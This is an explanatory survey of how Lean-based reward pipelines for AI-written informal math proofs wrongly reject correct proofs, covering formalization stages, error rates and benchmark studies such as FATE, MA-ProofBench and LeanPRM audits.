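# Correct informal proofs rejected by Lean-based rewards

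## How a Lean-based reward judges an informal proof

A Lean-based reward is a training signal for language models that write mathematics. The model writes a proof in ordinary prose, a second model translates it into the programming language Lean, and the first model earns the reward only if the translation passes Lean's checker. This method is attractive because Lean checks every step mechanically, while human graders are slow and expensive and language models make errors when they grade proofs. But the checker runs only on the translation, so a correct proof can receive no reward because something went wrong in translation, which makes it a false negative.

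### Lean, Mathlib and checked rewards

Lean is a proof assistant, which combines a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs with a program that checks them. *ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) briefly explains how it works. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and proving it means constructing an object of that type. Users rarely build these objects by hand. They write tactics, which are commands that either close an open goal or replace it with simpler goals, and Lean assembles the object in the background. A small trusted program, the kernel, then checks the object against the axioms. Some tactics perform a single small step, such as rewriting a term with a known equation. Others search for a proof automatically. For example, `omega` solves linear arithmetic problems over the integers and natural numbers.

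Most Lean proofs also draw on Mathlib, the main community library, which holds hundreds of thousands of theorems (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). A textbook can finish a proof with "by the pigeonhole principle", but the Lean version has to name the exact lemma and supply every hypothesis in the form the lemma requires.

Reinforcement learning can use a checker's verdicts to train a model, called the policy. Each answer the policy writes receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. When the policy writes Lean code directly, the reward is simple to define. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) uses 1 if the code proves the statement and 0 if it does not. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives a positive reward for full validation and a penalty for everything else, so syntax errors and timeouts receive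 the same penalty as logical gaps. Many of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Kim and Yun (2026) also build on in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Judging an informal proof also requires a formalizer, a model that translates the prose into Lean, and most failures occur in that translation.

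### One correct proof on its way to a reward

As a simple example, suppose the policy writes the following proof that in any group of at least two people, two have the same number of acquaintances within the group.

> Suppose there are n people and acquaintance is mutual. Each person knows between 0 and n − 1 of the others. If somebody knows nobody, then nobody knows everybody, so the values 0 and n − 1 cannot both occur. That leaves at most n − 1 values for n people, so two people must share a value.

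The proof is correct and a teacher would give it full marks.

**Formalizing the statement.** The formalizer has to choose Lean objects for "people", "acquaintance" and "number". Graph theory is the natural choice, with people as vertices, acquaintance as edges, and the number of acquaintances as a vertex's degree:

```lean
theorem same_degree {V : Type*} [Fintype V] (G : SimpleGraph V)
    [DecidableRel G.Adj] (h : 2 ≤ Fintype.card V) :
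    ∃ v w, v ≠ w ∧ G.degree v = G.degree w
```

Mathlib's simple graphs are symmetric and have no loops, so they already include the conventions that acquaintance is mutual and that nobody counts himself. A formalizer that wrote "knows" as an arbitrary relation would lose these conventions, and the theorem would become false. For example, in a group of two where B knows A but A does not know B, the counts are 1 and 0. Leaving out `h` also makes the theorem false, since a group of one does not contain two people. With either mistake, no Lean proof can exist, whatever the policy wrote. Leaving out `v ≠ w` instead makes the statement trivial, so a worthless proof could pass.

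This stage can be the hard part for research mathematics. Tan recalls that in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project to formalize a frontier theorem of Peter Scholze's, a team of experts spent a month on the statement of one key intermediate theorem. *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation* (Leang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) guards against bad statements by having GPT-4o translate the Lean back into English and check the result against the original question.

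**Formalizing the proof.** The formalizer has to fill in steps that the prose skipped. Degrees lie between 0 and n − 1, which is n possible values for n people, so the pigeonhole principle does not yet apply. The code needs a case split that the prose only implies. If some person has degree 0, every degree is at most n − 2. If nobody does, every degree lies between 1 and n − 1. Each case leaves n − 1 possible values, so the formalizer can then apply the pigeonhole lemma. The `omega` tactic can prove the inequalities, but it can't prove that a person who knows everybody else must know the person with degree 0, which requires facts about neighbourhoods in a graph. If a formalizer has the right plan but gets one lemma's name wrong, its code fails even though the theorem is true and the method is valid.

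When the translated proof is compiled, Lean runs the tactics and its kernel checks the result. Some failures at this step have nothing to do with the argument. Jana and colleagues point out that Lean versions are not backward compatible, so code written for an older version can fail with a newer library. Proofs can also run out of time. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds in their training runs, while Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) allowed 900 seconds per problem in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*. A clumsy but valid translation of the acquaintance proof might compile within 900 seconds but not within 15.

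Code that compiles proves the Lean statement, but that statement may differ from the one the policy addressed, and the Lean proof may differ from the policy's proof. Jana and colleagues check that the two statements are equivalent but do not compare the proofs. Gui and colleagues require the code to compile, its statement to match the prose statement, and its proof to match the prose proof. A language model judges both matches.

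Suppose the formalizer ignores the case split and proves the acquaintance theorem another way. A check on statements alone accepts the result, as it would even if the policy had written nonsense, while a check on proofs rejects it even though the policy was right. Formalizers do depart from the proofs they are given. When Gui and colleagues altered a single number or symbol in a proof, the five models not built for translating proofs carried the change into Lean in only 6.3% of the cases with a clear outcome, on average. In the rest, they restored the original. A pipeline meant to catch bad proofs therefore needs to compare the proofs too, but this comparison adds errors of its own. In a manual check of 100 verdicts of each kind, Gui and colleagues agreed with the judge on 94 statements and 90 proofs.

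With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy receives a 1 or a 0, and a 0 doesn't show at which stage the proof was rejected. Leang and colleagues keep slightly more information by sorting answers into "verified", "false" (Lean refuted a step) and "error" (the code did not run). They send errors back to the formalizer for up to five rounds, which raised the share of code that ran from 60% to 87%. Only verified and false answers go into training, where the model learns to prefer the verified ones. A proof that remains an "error" therefore counts neither for nor against the policy, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give it a 0.

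### Whole proofs, single steps, and one model for both jobs

The walk-through assumed a formalizer that translates the whole proof at once, as in *ProofBridge*. Many pipelines instead use one tool to formalize the statement and another to look for a Lean proof of it. Jana and colleagues warn that errors cascade in this set-up, because the second tool cannot succeed if the first gets the statement wrong. The set-up also poses a problem for rewarding informal proofs, because in the version they tested, the second tool works from the Lean statement alone. A pass therefore shows only that the theorem is provable.

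Other systems check a proof step by step. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) have a model write each sentence of a proof together with the Lean step that carries it out. The sentence with the first Lean failure and all later sentences are labeled "incorrect". In the acquaintance proof, a failure at "at most n − 1 values" would also label the last clause incorrect, although it is correct. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recognize that a Lean step can fail when the mathematics is right, for example when a lemma is applied where its formal hypotheses do not hold, a rewrite goes in the wrong direction, or an automated tactic is given a goal it cannot prove. A second model tries to distinguish such failures from mathematical errors and gets one attempt to repair syntax. The pipeline discards a proof if the second model attributes its first failure to formalization. The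 labels are used to train a verifier that reads prose, not to reward a policy directly, although Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest using the verifier as a reward.

Translating a proof step by step brings a difficulty that whole-proof translation can sometimes avoid. Lean checks each step against the current goal, and *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a step can be true in isolation but unusable there, for example because it proves a statement of a different type. "Some number occurs twice in the list of degrees" is true and is what the prose means, but the goal requires two distinct vertices, so the formal proof also needs an argument that derives them from the repeated number.

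Systems also differ in when they run the check. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang et al., 2026) contrasts HERMES, which checks steps in Lean during reasoning and needs mature formal libraries to do so, with Safe, which audits a finished chain of steps. In the paper's own system, the model receives formal feedback as it reasons, but the correctness reward depends on the final answer, so a failed formalization does not by itself make the policy lose that reward.

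The remaining arrangement has no separate formalizer. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed AI4Math team, trains one model that starts from a Lean statement, reasons in natural language, searches Mathlib, and writes the Lean proof lemma by lemma. The reward is 1 if Lean verifies the finished proof and −1 otherwise, and the informal reasoning is not graded. If the model finds the acquaintance argument but cannot code the case split, it gets −1, the same as if it had found no argument. However, it receives Lean's error messages and can change its argument to one that it can code, which a policy cannot do if its prose goes to an outside formalizer.

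### What a failed compilation means

Lean's reputation for certainty rests on its kernel, which only guarantees the proofs it accepts. If code compiles without placeholders or extra axioms, the Lean statement has a proof. Placeholders must be checked for because Lean reports the keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof, as a warning rather than an error. If code fails to compile, that code is not a proof, but the failure doesn't show that other code the formalizer might have written would also fail, much less that the informal proof is wrong.

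A prover given the same informal proof can fail on one attempt and succeed on another. Jana and colleagues gave Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, a small Lean prover, the 244 theorems of a competition benchmark with their informal proofs. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The prover wrote a complete proof that compiled for 26% of the theorems with one attempt each, and for 75% with 32 attempts each.

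Proving the negation of a step in Lean would be evidence that the argument is wrong, and some pipelines try this. But the refutation applies only to the Lean version of the step. The mistranslated acquaintance theorem, for example, allows one-sided acquaintances, so it can be refuted in a line or two even though the informal proof is correct.

### Two error rates and a product

A proof is correct or incorrect, and the pipeline accepts or rejects it, which makes four outcomes:

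| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | a | b (false negatives) |
| Incorrect proof | c (false positives) | d |

The false-negative rate is b/(a + b), the share of correct proofs that the pipeline rejects. The wrong share of rejections is b/(b + d), the share of rejected proofs that were correct. These are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Leang and colleagues marked 54 answers by hand and found a = 32, b = 3, c = 5 and d = 14. The false-negative rate is therefore 3/35, or about 9%, and the wrong share of rejections is 3/17, or about 18%. Both figures make the pipeline look better than it is, because all 54 answers had run in Lean, so the sample excludes proofs rejected because their code would not run.

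The share of rejections that are wrong also depends on how often the policy's proofs are correct. Suppose a checker rejects half of all correct proofs and every incorrect one. If 80 of a policy's 100 proofs are correct, the checker rejects 60 proofs, and 40 of those rejections (67%) are wrong. If only 10 are correct, the same checker rejects 95 proofs, and 5 of those rejections (about 5%) are wrong.

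The false-negative rate itself builds up stage by stage. A correct proof normally gets through only if the formalizer states the theorem faithfully, then produces a proof that compiles, and then the comparison recognizes the match. The chance of acceptance is the product of these successes, each taken given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(accepted | correct) = P(statement) × P(compiles | statement) × P(match | statement, compiles)

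With invented values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for the three stages, the product is about 0.49, so the pipeline rejects just over half of all correct proofs. A few more may be accepted by luck, when a lax comparison passes a wrong statement. Raising the compilation stage from 0.6 to 0.8 would increase acceptance to 0.65, whereas a flawless comparison would increase it only to 0.54. Long proofs are affected most when every step must pass separately. If each of ten steps has an invented 0.95 chance of passing, given that the earlier ones passed, the whole proof has about a 0.60 chance.

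A correct informal proof can be rejected for three reasons. First, Mathlib may lack a definition or theorem that the proof relies on, so the formalizer would have to build it first. Second, Mathlib may have everything necessary, but the formalizer picks the wrong lemma or cannot fit the pieces together. Third, the proof's style may be hard to formalize, such as an argument by picture, colouring or symmetry that takes two lines of prose but pages of code. The acquaintance proof avoids the first problem because Mathlib has graphs, degrees and the pigeonhole principle, but its unstated case split could still lead to either of the other two.

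## Graded informal proofs compared with their Lean results

Several research groups have studied how many correct proofs could be rejected because a formalizer is poor at Lean. They gave models a set of theorems, graded the proofs the models wrote in prose, and compared the grades with what Lean accepted on the same problems. The gaps are very large. In the most careful of these studies, one model proved 71 of 100 theorems correctly in prose and none in Lean. But most of the figures come from models that translated their own proofs and could not run the code, so they don't reliably indicate how many correct proofs a better-equipped formalizer would reject.

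### Expert grades in graduate algebra

*FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested models on abstract and commutative algebra. Its benchmark consists of FATE-M, with 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H, with 100 problems at the level of honors or graduate exams, and FATE-X, with 100 problems at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams. Algebra PhD students and postdocs, each given five problems from the two harder parts and two and a half hours, solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems.

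Specialists wrote and reviewed the Lean statements, so the models only had to supply proofs. Each model got 64 attempts per problem. An attempt failed if it did not compile within 300 seconds, changed the theorem or left a `sorry`. Every model whose reasoning was visible worked out a proof in prose, without being told to, before translating it into Lean, so the prose could be compared with the Lean result. Algebraists at PhD or postdoctoral level studied a reference proof for each problem, then graded one prose proof per model, ignoring the code. Reasoning models spread their arguments over long outputs, so the graders gathered everything that supported the final proof. This is somewhat generous, since a teacher might grade only the final write-up.

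DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, and the other three models have special training in writing Lean proofs.

| Model | FATE-H prose, pass@1 | FATE-H Lean, pass@1 | FATE-H Lean, pass@64 | FATE-X prose, pass@1 | FATE-X Lean, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0.0% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 0.4% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
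| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 0.5% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

None of R1's 6,400 attempts at FATE-H passed in Lean. If a reward had depended on R1 formalizing its own proofs, all 71 correct informal proofs would have received no reward, a false-negative rate of 100%. The specialized provers did slightly better in Lean but much worse on informal proofs, which raises the question of how their training affected their mathematical ability.

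Jiang and colleagues mainly compare one attempt in prose with 64 attempts in Lean. The extra attempts favour Lean, and the gap grows slightly when both sides get one attempt. The model reasons afresh in each Lean attempt rather than translating the same proof 64 times, so the results can't show how often a persistent formalizer would eventually succeed with a given argument.

The gap also appears on the textbook exercises of FATE-M, where R1's informal proofs were correct 94.7% of the time but a single Lean attempt succeeded only 7.4% of the time. Even if every successful attempt followed a correct informal proof, Lean accepted only about 8% of the correct proofs, so the false-negative rate was at least roughly 92%.

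Asking R1 for Lean also made its informal proofs worse. On FATE-X, 43% of them were correct when it got only the informal problem and wrote only prose, compared with 33% when it also had to produce Lean. Telling it to write out the mathematics before the code did not help (32%). R1 is therefore probably better at mathematics than the main comparison suggests.

### What goes wrong in the code

Lean experts reviewed the FATE-H attempts whose informal proofs the graders had accepted, 71 from R1 and 39 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, to find out why correct arguments failed. They counted how many attempts contained each type of error.

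| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib hallucination | 70 of 71 | 35 of 39 |
| Lean proficiency | 70 of 71 | 36 of 39 |
| Altered header | 63 of 71 | not counted |
| Other general lapses | 18 of 71 | 19 of 39 |
| Misalignment | 0 of 71 | 3 of 39 |

A Mathlib hallucination is a reference to a theorem or definition that does not exist, or the wrong use of one that does. In one attempt, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 set out to show that a subgroup of index n contains a normal subgroup of index at most n!. The standard proof lets the group act on the subgroup's cosets and takes the kernel of that action. The code therefore needs the fact that kernels are normal, which every algebra student knows:

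```lean
have K_normal : K.Normal := MonoidHom.ker_normal ψ
```

Mathlib has this theorem, but calls it `MonoidHom.normal_ker`, so the line fails.

Lean proficiency errors concern the language and its conventions. The same attempt has to show that the number of cosets, written `Fintype.card (G ⧸ H)`, equals n. It takes the assumption `hH`, that the subgroup has index n, rewrites it with a lemma that expresses the index as a number of cosets, and offers the result as the proof:

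```lean
exact hH
```

Informally, there is nothing to prove, because the index is by definition the number of cosets. But Lean has several functions for the size of a finite collection. The rewritten assumption most likely uses `Nat.card` while the goal uses `Fintype.card`, and `exact` does not accept one for the other. A human Lean user would read the error message and insert a conversion lemma, but the models in this test received no error messages.

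The general lapses are cruder. R1 often changed the header, the lines at the top of a file that import libraries and open namespaces, despite instructions to leave the given statement alone. The checker substituted its own import line, so a wrong import was not necessarily fatal. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes got stuck restating the same claim inside its own proof, and sometimes gave up on the substance, as in this line from a proof about a linear map:

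```lean
sorry -- Injectivity
```

Misalignment means that the Lean proof departs from the prose. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 argued correctly that sin 1° is algebraic, because it can be written in terms of a 360th root of unity. Its code ignored this and tried another route:

```lean
exact IsIntegral.of_finite ℚ ℝ (sin (π / 180))
```

This would work if the real numbers were a finite-dimensional vector space over the rationals, which they are not. The Lean code rarely departed from the informal proof like this, so the difficulty on these problems was getting the code to compile rather than keeping it faithful. Departures may have been rare partly because each model was translating its own reasoning. Gui and colleagues tested formalizers on proofs the formalizers had not written, and the resulting code often departed from those proofs.

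Jiang and colleagues suggest that retrieval could help, with the model searching Mathlib for the exact names and types of relevant theorems. A search would have found `normal_ker`. They did not test the idea, and their own count suggests a limit. If retrieval had removed every hallucination from R1's 71 attempts, 70 would still have contained a Lean proficiency error. Accurate type information might fix some of those too. Others can only be fixed by running the code because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, the result of a complex call to the simplification tactic `simp` is very hard to predict. Retrieval also finds nothing when the theorem is absent from Mathlib, and the hallucination count does not separate absent theorems from misremembered names.

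### The same gap in analysis

Algebra is one of Mathlib's best-developed areas. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on mathematical analysis instead. It contains 100 undergraduate theorems (Level I) and 100 from PhD qualifying exams (Level II). Human experts wrote the Lean statements, and three more experts reviewed each one. Pu and colleagues also had each of three open models write one informal proof per problem, which GPT-5.5 graded as 0, 0.5 or 1. The prose columns below count only proofs that scored 1.

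| Model | Level I prose | Level I Lean, pass@1 | Level I Lean, pass@32 | Level II prose | Level II Lean, pass@1 | Level II Lean, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90% | 0.06% | 1% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85% | 2.09% | 7% | 66% | 0.66% | 2% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 66% | 0.03% | 1% | 42% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best Lean results, solving 16% of Level I and 5% of Level II at pass@8. It graded the informal proofs, but its own were not graded, so the gap between its informal and Lean results is unknown.

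This design is weaker than FATE's in two ways. First, the graded proofs came from a separate run in which the models wrote only prose, so they are not the arguments that the models tried to formalize. A prose-only task also makes the informal results look better, as it did for R1 on FATE-X. Second, the grader was a language model, which may pass proofs with subtle holes. But it would have to be wrong very often to explain the result. If half of GLM-5.1's 90 accepted proofs on Level I were flawed, the model would still have 45 correct proofs in prose and about one success in Lean after 32 attempts per problem.

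The grader's errors matter more for the ranking of the models. GLM-5.1 scored higher than DeepSeek-V3.2 in prose but lower in Lean. The five-point difference in prose on Level I could easily be noise, but the nine-point difference on Level II is less likely to be. Nemotron-3-Nano's results are better evidence. It is a small model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time, and its training included many Lean proofs. It solved 2.12% of Level I in one attempt, about 35 times GLM-5.1's rate. It is hard to believe that Nemotron is better at analysis, so familiarity with Lean probably explains most of the difference.

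Pu and colleagues also sorted samples of failed attempts from three models by type of error. The most common errors were invented or misused Mathlib references and unfinished proofs. Some errors were specific to analysis. Mathlib gives the measure of a set as an extended non-negative real number, which may be infinite, while ordinary distances are real numbers. Models often mixed up the two types, a distinction textbooks rarely mention. Unlike the FATE count, this one wasn't restricted to attempts whose informal proof was correct, so a `sorry` in the sample may cover a step that the model couldn't prove informally either.

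### A sound method and a false Lean target

A large gap between prose and Lean scores is easy to read as a measure of poor translation, but one case shows how something else can be at fault. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MathCoPilot*, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 an integral of the form

I(x) = ∫ g(t) e^(x f(t)) dt, for t from −0.8 to −0.1,

and asked them to prove an approximation for large x. All three chose the right tool, Laplace's method. The function f increases over the whole interval, so when x is large almost all of the integral comes from values of t close to the right endpoint b = −0.1. Near that point one can replace f by a straight line and g by a constant, which gives

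I(x) ≈ g(b) e^(x f(b)) / (x f′(b)) ≈ −0.325 e^(3.8902x) / x.

This matches the benchmark's answer, −0.32 e^(3.89x)/x, when rounded to two decimal places. But all three Lean files contain only the theorem followed by `sorry`. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that Mathlib has no library for Laplace's method and that the theorem was impossible to complete without placeholders.

No one could have finished this proof in Lean, because the Lean theorem is false. It claims that the difference between I(x) and the rounded formula approaches zero as x grows. The true exponent is slightly larger than 3.89, so the difference instead grows without bound. Exact constants would not make the theorem true either. Laplace's method makes the relative error small, but a small relative error in an exponentially growing quantity is still a huge absolute error.

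The mistake also appears in one of the informal proofs. Opus concluded that the difference tends to zero, or is at least suitably bounded, which does not follow. A strict grader would accept its use of Laplace's method but reject that last step. The case is therefore only partly an example of correct proofs failing in Lean, and the failure comes from translating the statement, not the proof.

Zhang and colleagues got further with a similar integral. Its Lean statement was also defective, and six baseline attempts (three models, each working in two ways) had ended in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. MathCoPilot, an interactive system that breaks a proof into small steps which a mathematician can inspect and redirect, replaced the target with the exact formula and separate bounds on the rounding. It then split the argument into about a dozen steps, including the missing piece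 of Laplace's method, and Lean accepted them all. The lack of a ready-made theorem therefore made the proof harder to formalize but did not prevent it. In a training pipeline, a formalizer that improved a statement this way would still have to pass the comparison stage, which checks that the problem has not changed.

### Would a separate formalizer do better?

In the FATE and MA-ProofBench comparisons, the same model wrote each proof and formalized it in Lean. A typical reward pipeline sends the policy's prose to a different model, which could be much better at Lean than the policy is. Jiang and colleagues recommend this division of labour. They argue that the models they tested already reasoned and translated in largely separate stages, that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prose was less accurate than R1's, and that R1's prose was more accurate when it did not have to produce Lean. They did not give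 R1's 71 correct proofs to a strong formalizer with access to search and error messages, so their 100% rejection rate applies only to R1 formalizing its own proofs without that access.

Indirect evidence suggests that better tools would lower that rate considerably. Zhang and colleagues took 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed to prove in FormalMATH, a benchmark of formalized problems. Their full system, with library search and repeated Lean feedback, proved nine on its first pass and ten after further work on individual steps. Some of that improvement may come from making more attempts, and the system also lets a mathematician guide it. Leang and colleagues likewise got much more code to run by sending errors back to their formalizer.

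Writing an informal proof first also helps models write Lean proofs. On 21 FormalMATH problems, the three models together completed 20 Lean proofs in 63 attempts when they wrote an informal proof first, and 10 in 63 when they started from the formal statement. Every attempt still failed in three of the seven subject areas, including integrals and series.

Dividing the work between models also creates losses. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) paired a model that formalizes statements with one that proves them, and tested the pair on miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition problems. The accuracy reported in the literature was about 97% for the best statement formalizer and 70.8% for Kimina-Prover. If both figures had held when the models were combined, the pair would have solved about 69% of the problems, but it solved 34.8%.

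Ospanov and colleagues found two main causes. The 97% came from an automated judge, while human reviewers put the same formalizer's accuracy at about 66%. Many of miniF2F's official Lean statements were also easier than the original problems, so a prover that did well on them struggled with faithful translations. After the benchmark was corrected, the best pair reached 70%. The study tested the translation of statements, not informal proofs, but it suggests that models tested on FATE and MA-ProofBench skip an error-prone stage because experts supply the statements. It also gives some reason for caution about the GPT-5.5 grades, although judging a proof is a different task from judging a translation.

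In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on two theorems from the numerical analysis of differential equations. Both models failed on both theorems when GPT-5.4 had written the Lean statements, and succeeded on both when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them. The provers and the mathematics were the same, and the wording of the Lean file decided the outcome. However, the sample is tiny, and the successful files assumed the deep analytic results as axioms, which a strict reward would not allow.

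A specialized prover may also fail to follow another model's reasoning. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to break hard olympiad problems into intermediate lemmas stated in Lean, and a small version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to prove as many as it could. This method solved five olympiad problems on which, as far as they knew, no open-source prover had reported success. But when they gave the prover the proved lemmas and asked for the main theorem, it often started from scratch without using them, so they used general reasoning models for the final step. A formalizer that disregarded its input in the same way might prove the theorem without following the argument that the pipeline was supposed to judge.

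### How far the gap has closed

The best-known example of the gap comes from PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in North America. Liang and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation by Dekoninck and colleagues in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved over 80% of the problems in prose, according to human graders, while the best Lean prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved under 8%. Because these are different models, the difficulty of translating proofs into Lean does not explain the whole difference. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was much weaker than R1 on FATE-H even in prose, so some of its Putnam failures were probably due to weaker mathematical ability.

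Those numbers no longer describe what Lean provers can do. Seed-Prover 1.5, the ByteDance system that searches Mathlib and receives Lean's error messages as it works, solved 88% of PutnamBench, 80% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, according to its developers in December 2025. The 2025 provers in the FATE study solved at most 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X. Seed-Prover's Lean score on FATE-H is also higher than R1's score in prose, so the gap on those graduate algebra problems was evidently not permanent. Search combined with feedback is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the scores cannot separate their effects from those of extra training and computation.

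Results in mathematical analysis look less settled. GPT-5.5 scored 16% and 5% on MA-ProofBench in 2026, but it wrote whole proofs without feedback, and Pu and colleagues did not test Seed-Prover 1.5 or any similar system.

High scores in Lean also don't show that a system can formalize someone else's argument. Seed-Prover 1.5 can switch to an argument that is easier to code, so a model like it could solve 80% of FATE-H by choosing convenient proofs and still fail to formalize many correct proofs that take a different route.

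## Audits of what Lean-based checkers reject

Comparing a model's scores in prose and in Lean shows how many correct proofs a checker might reject, but finding out whether a particular rejection was wrong requires examining the proof itself. Two studies from October 2026 examined rejected proofs individually. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used a language model to audit LeanPRM, their system that pairs each sentence of a proof with a Lean step. The auditor found no error in 20 of 47 proofs that LeanPRM had labeled incorrect. In *LeanSide*, Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tested a system that checks students' linear algebra proofs. It rejected 15 of the 56 proofs that human experts considered fully correct.

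### How LeanPRM sorts its failures

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues began with about 17,800 theorems already stated in Lean, mostly in algebra, inequalities and number theory. A Claude model wrote one proof attempt for each theorem in these paired steps. The researchers withheld Lean's error messages because they wanted genuine mistakes to label, and a model that saw the messages would have fixed its mistakes or given up.

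That choice also leaves purely formal mistakes in the code, so LeanPRM probably rejects more correct steps than a pipeline that sends errors back to its formalizer. However, the prompt requires every sentence to match one small Lean step, which probably makes these proofs easier to translate than proofs that a policy writes freely.

When the code fails, a second model reads the proof and the error message and chooses a verdict. "Repair" is for valid mathematics with a surface fault, such as a missing bracket or a renamed lemma. "Discard" is for ill-posed theorems, malformed output, and prose that doesn't match its Lean code. "Reasoning error" is for steps that are false, unjustified or incomplete. When repairing a proof, the model may not swap one tactic for another or add a fact. A sound step that needs a different tactic therefore fits none of these descriptions, and many such steps were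 labeled reasoning errors. The second model also assigns each reasoning error to one of ten classes, four of which describe failures of formalization rather than of mathematics.

One attempt tries to prove that if d divides n, then 2^d − 1 divides 2^n − 1. Its third step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, with x = 2^d and y = 1, which nearly completes the proof. But the Lean code cites this lemma under a name that the installed version of Mathlib does not accept. The second model could have corrected the name. Instead, it recorded a reasoning error of the class "theorem misapplication". LeanPRM labels every step after a failure as incorrect, so this one wrong name gave three of the proof's five steps the wrong label.

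### Rereading the rejected proofs

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a stratified sample of 100 proofs with the labels hidden and asked it to name the first wrong or unjustified step, if any. It gave a usable answer for 99.

| | Labeled correct | Labeled incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 found no error | 51 | 20 |
| Opus 5 found an error | 1 | 27 |

If Opus 5 was right every time, 20 of the 47 rejections (43%) were wrong. The false-negative rate is the share of correct proofs that were rejected. Opus 5 marked 71 proofs as correct (51 accepted and 20 rejected), so the rate in this sample is 20/71, or 28%.

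That second figure depends on how many proofs of each label the researchers drew. If they had drawn twice as many rejected proofs from the same pipeline, they could have expected about 40 wrongful rejections among 91 correct proofs, a rate of 44%. The full pool had a similar balance to the sample, with 6,370 proofs labeled correct and 6,637 labeled incorrect. Applying the sample's proportions to the pool gives a false-negative rate of about 31%, provided the researchers stratified by label alone.

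Even this adjusted rate applies only to this selection of problems. In the final corpus, three quarters of the proofs from NuminaMath, from which the researchers picked hard problems, are labeled incorrect, compared with about 6% of those from Lean-Workbook, an easier source. The rate also leaves out almost 3,900 theorems for which the pipeline never produced a labeled proof, and some of the attempts to prove them may have been correct.

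Opus 5 makes mistakes too. Its balanced accuracy was 81.8% on a benchmark of olympiad proofs with human grades, so its error rates on correct and flawed proofs averaged about 18%. If it overlooked the error in 18% of flawed proofs, it would have passed about 8 of the 47 rejected proofs even if every rejection was right. It passed 20, and correcting for oversights at that rate lowers the estimated share of wrong rejections from 43% to about 31%. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected 43% runs from about 30% to 57%. Claude models also wrote the proofs, so Opus 5 may share some of their blind spots.

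### Failures by cause

In a second audit, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues looked at where the wrongful rejections came from. For six of the ten classes, they showed Opus 5 thirty steps at which a proof had first failed and asked it whether each step was true and adequately justified by the steps before it.

| Class of first failure | Type | Share of incorrect proofs | Steps Opus 5 considered sound |
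|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formalization | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplication | Formalization | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
| Other | Formalization | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Automation misuse | Formalization | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

In the formalization classes, Opus 5 considered 77% to 93% of the steps sound. In the two largest mathematical classes it was 43%.

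Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues state that the formalization classes make up 35.8% of incorrect proofs, but the four rows add up to only 34.8%. Rounding could explain at most 0.2 points of the difference. The corpus counts support the larger figure, since removing these classes cut the corpus from 13,007 proofs to 10,634, and the 2,373 removed proofs are 35.8% of the 6,637 labeled incorrect. The missing point amounts to about 66 proofs, which may be failures that the second model recorded without a class. The paper mentions such failures but does not give their number.

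Weighting each class by its share gives another estimate of how many rejections were wrong. Sound steps in the formalization classes account for about 29% of all rejections, and those in the two mathematical classes for another 14%. The total is 43% even if every failure in the four unaudited classes was a real error. The two audits agree fairly well, although they measured different things, since a proof can be sound at the step where Lean fails and go wrong later.

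### What the filter leaves in

After the audit, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure belonged to a formalization class. By the audit's figures, about one in six of the removed proofs had a real error at the flagged step, so the filter removes some correct labels along with many incorrect ones.

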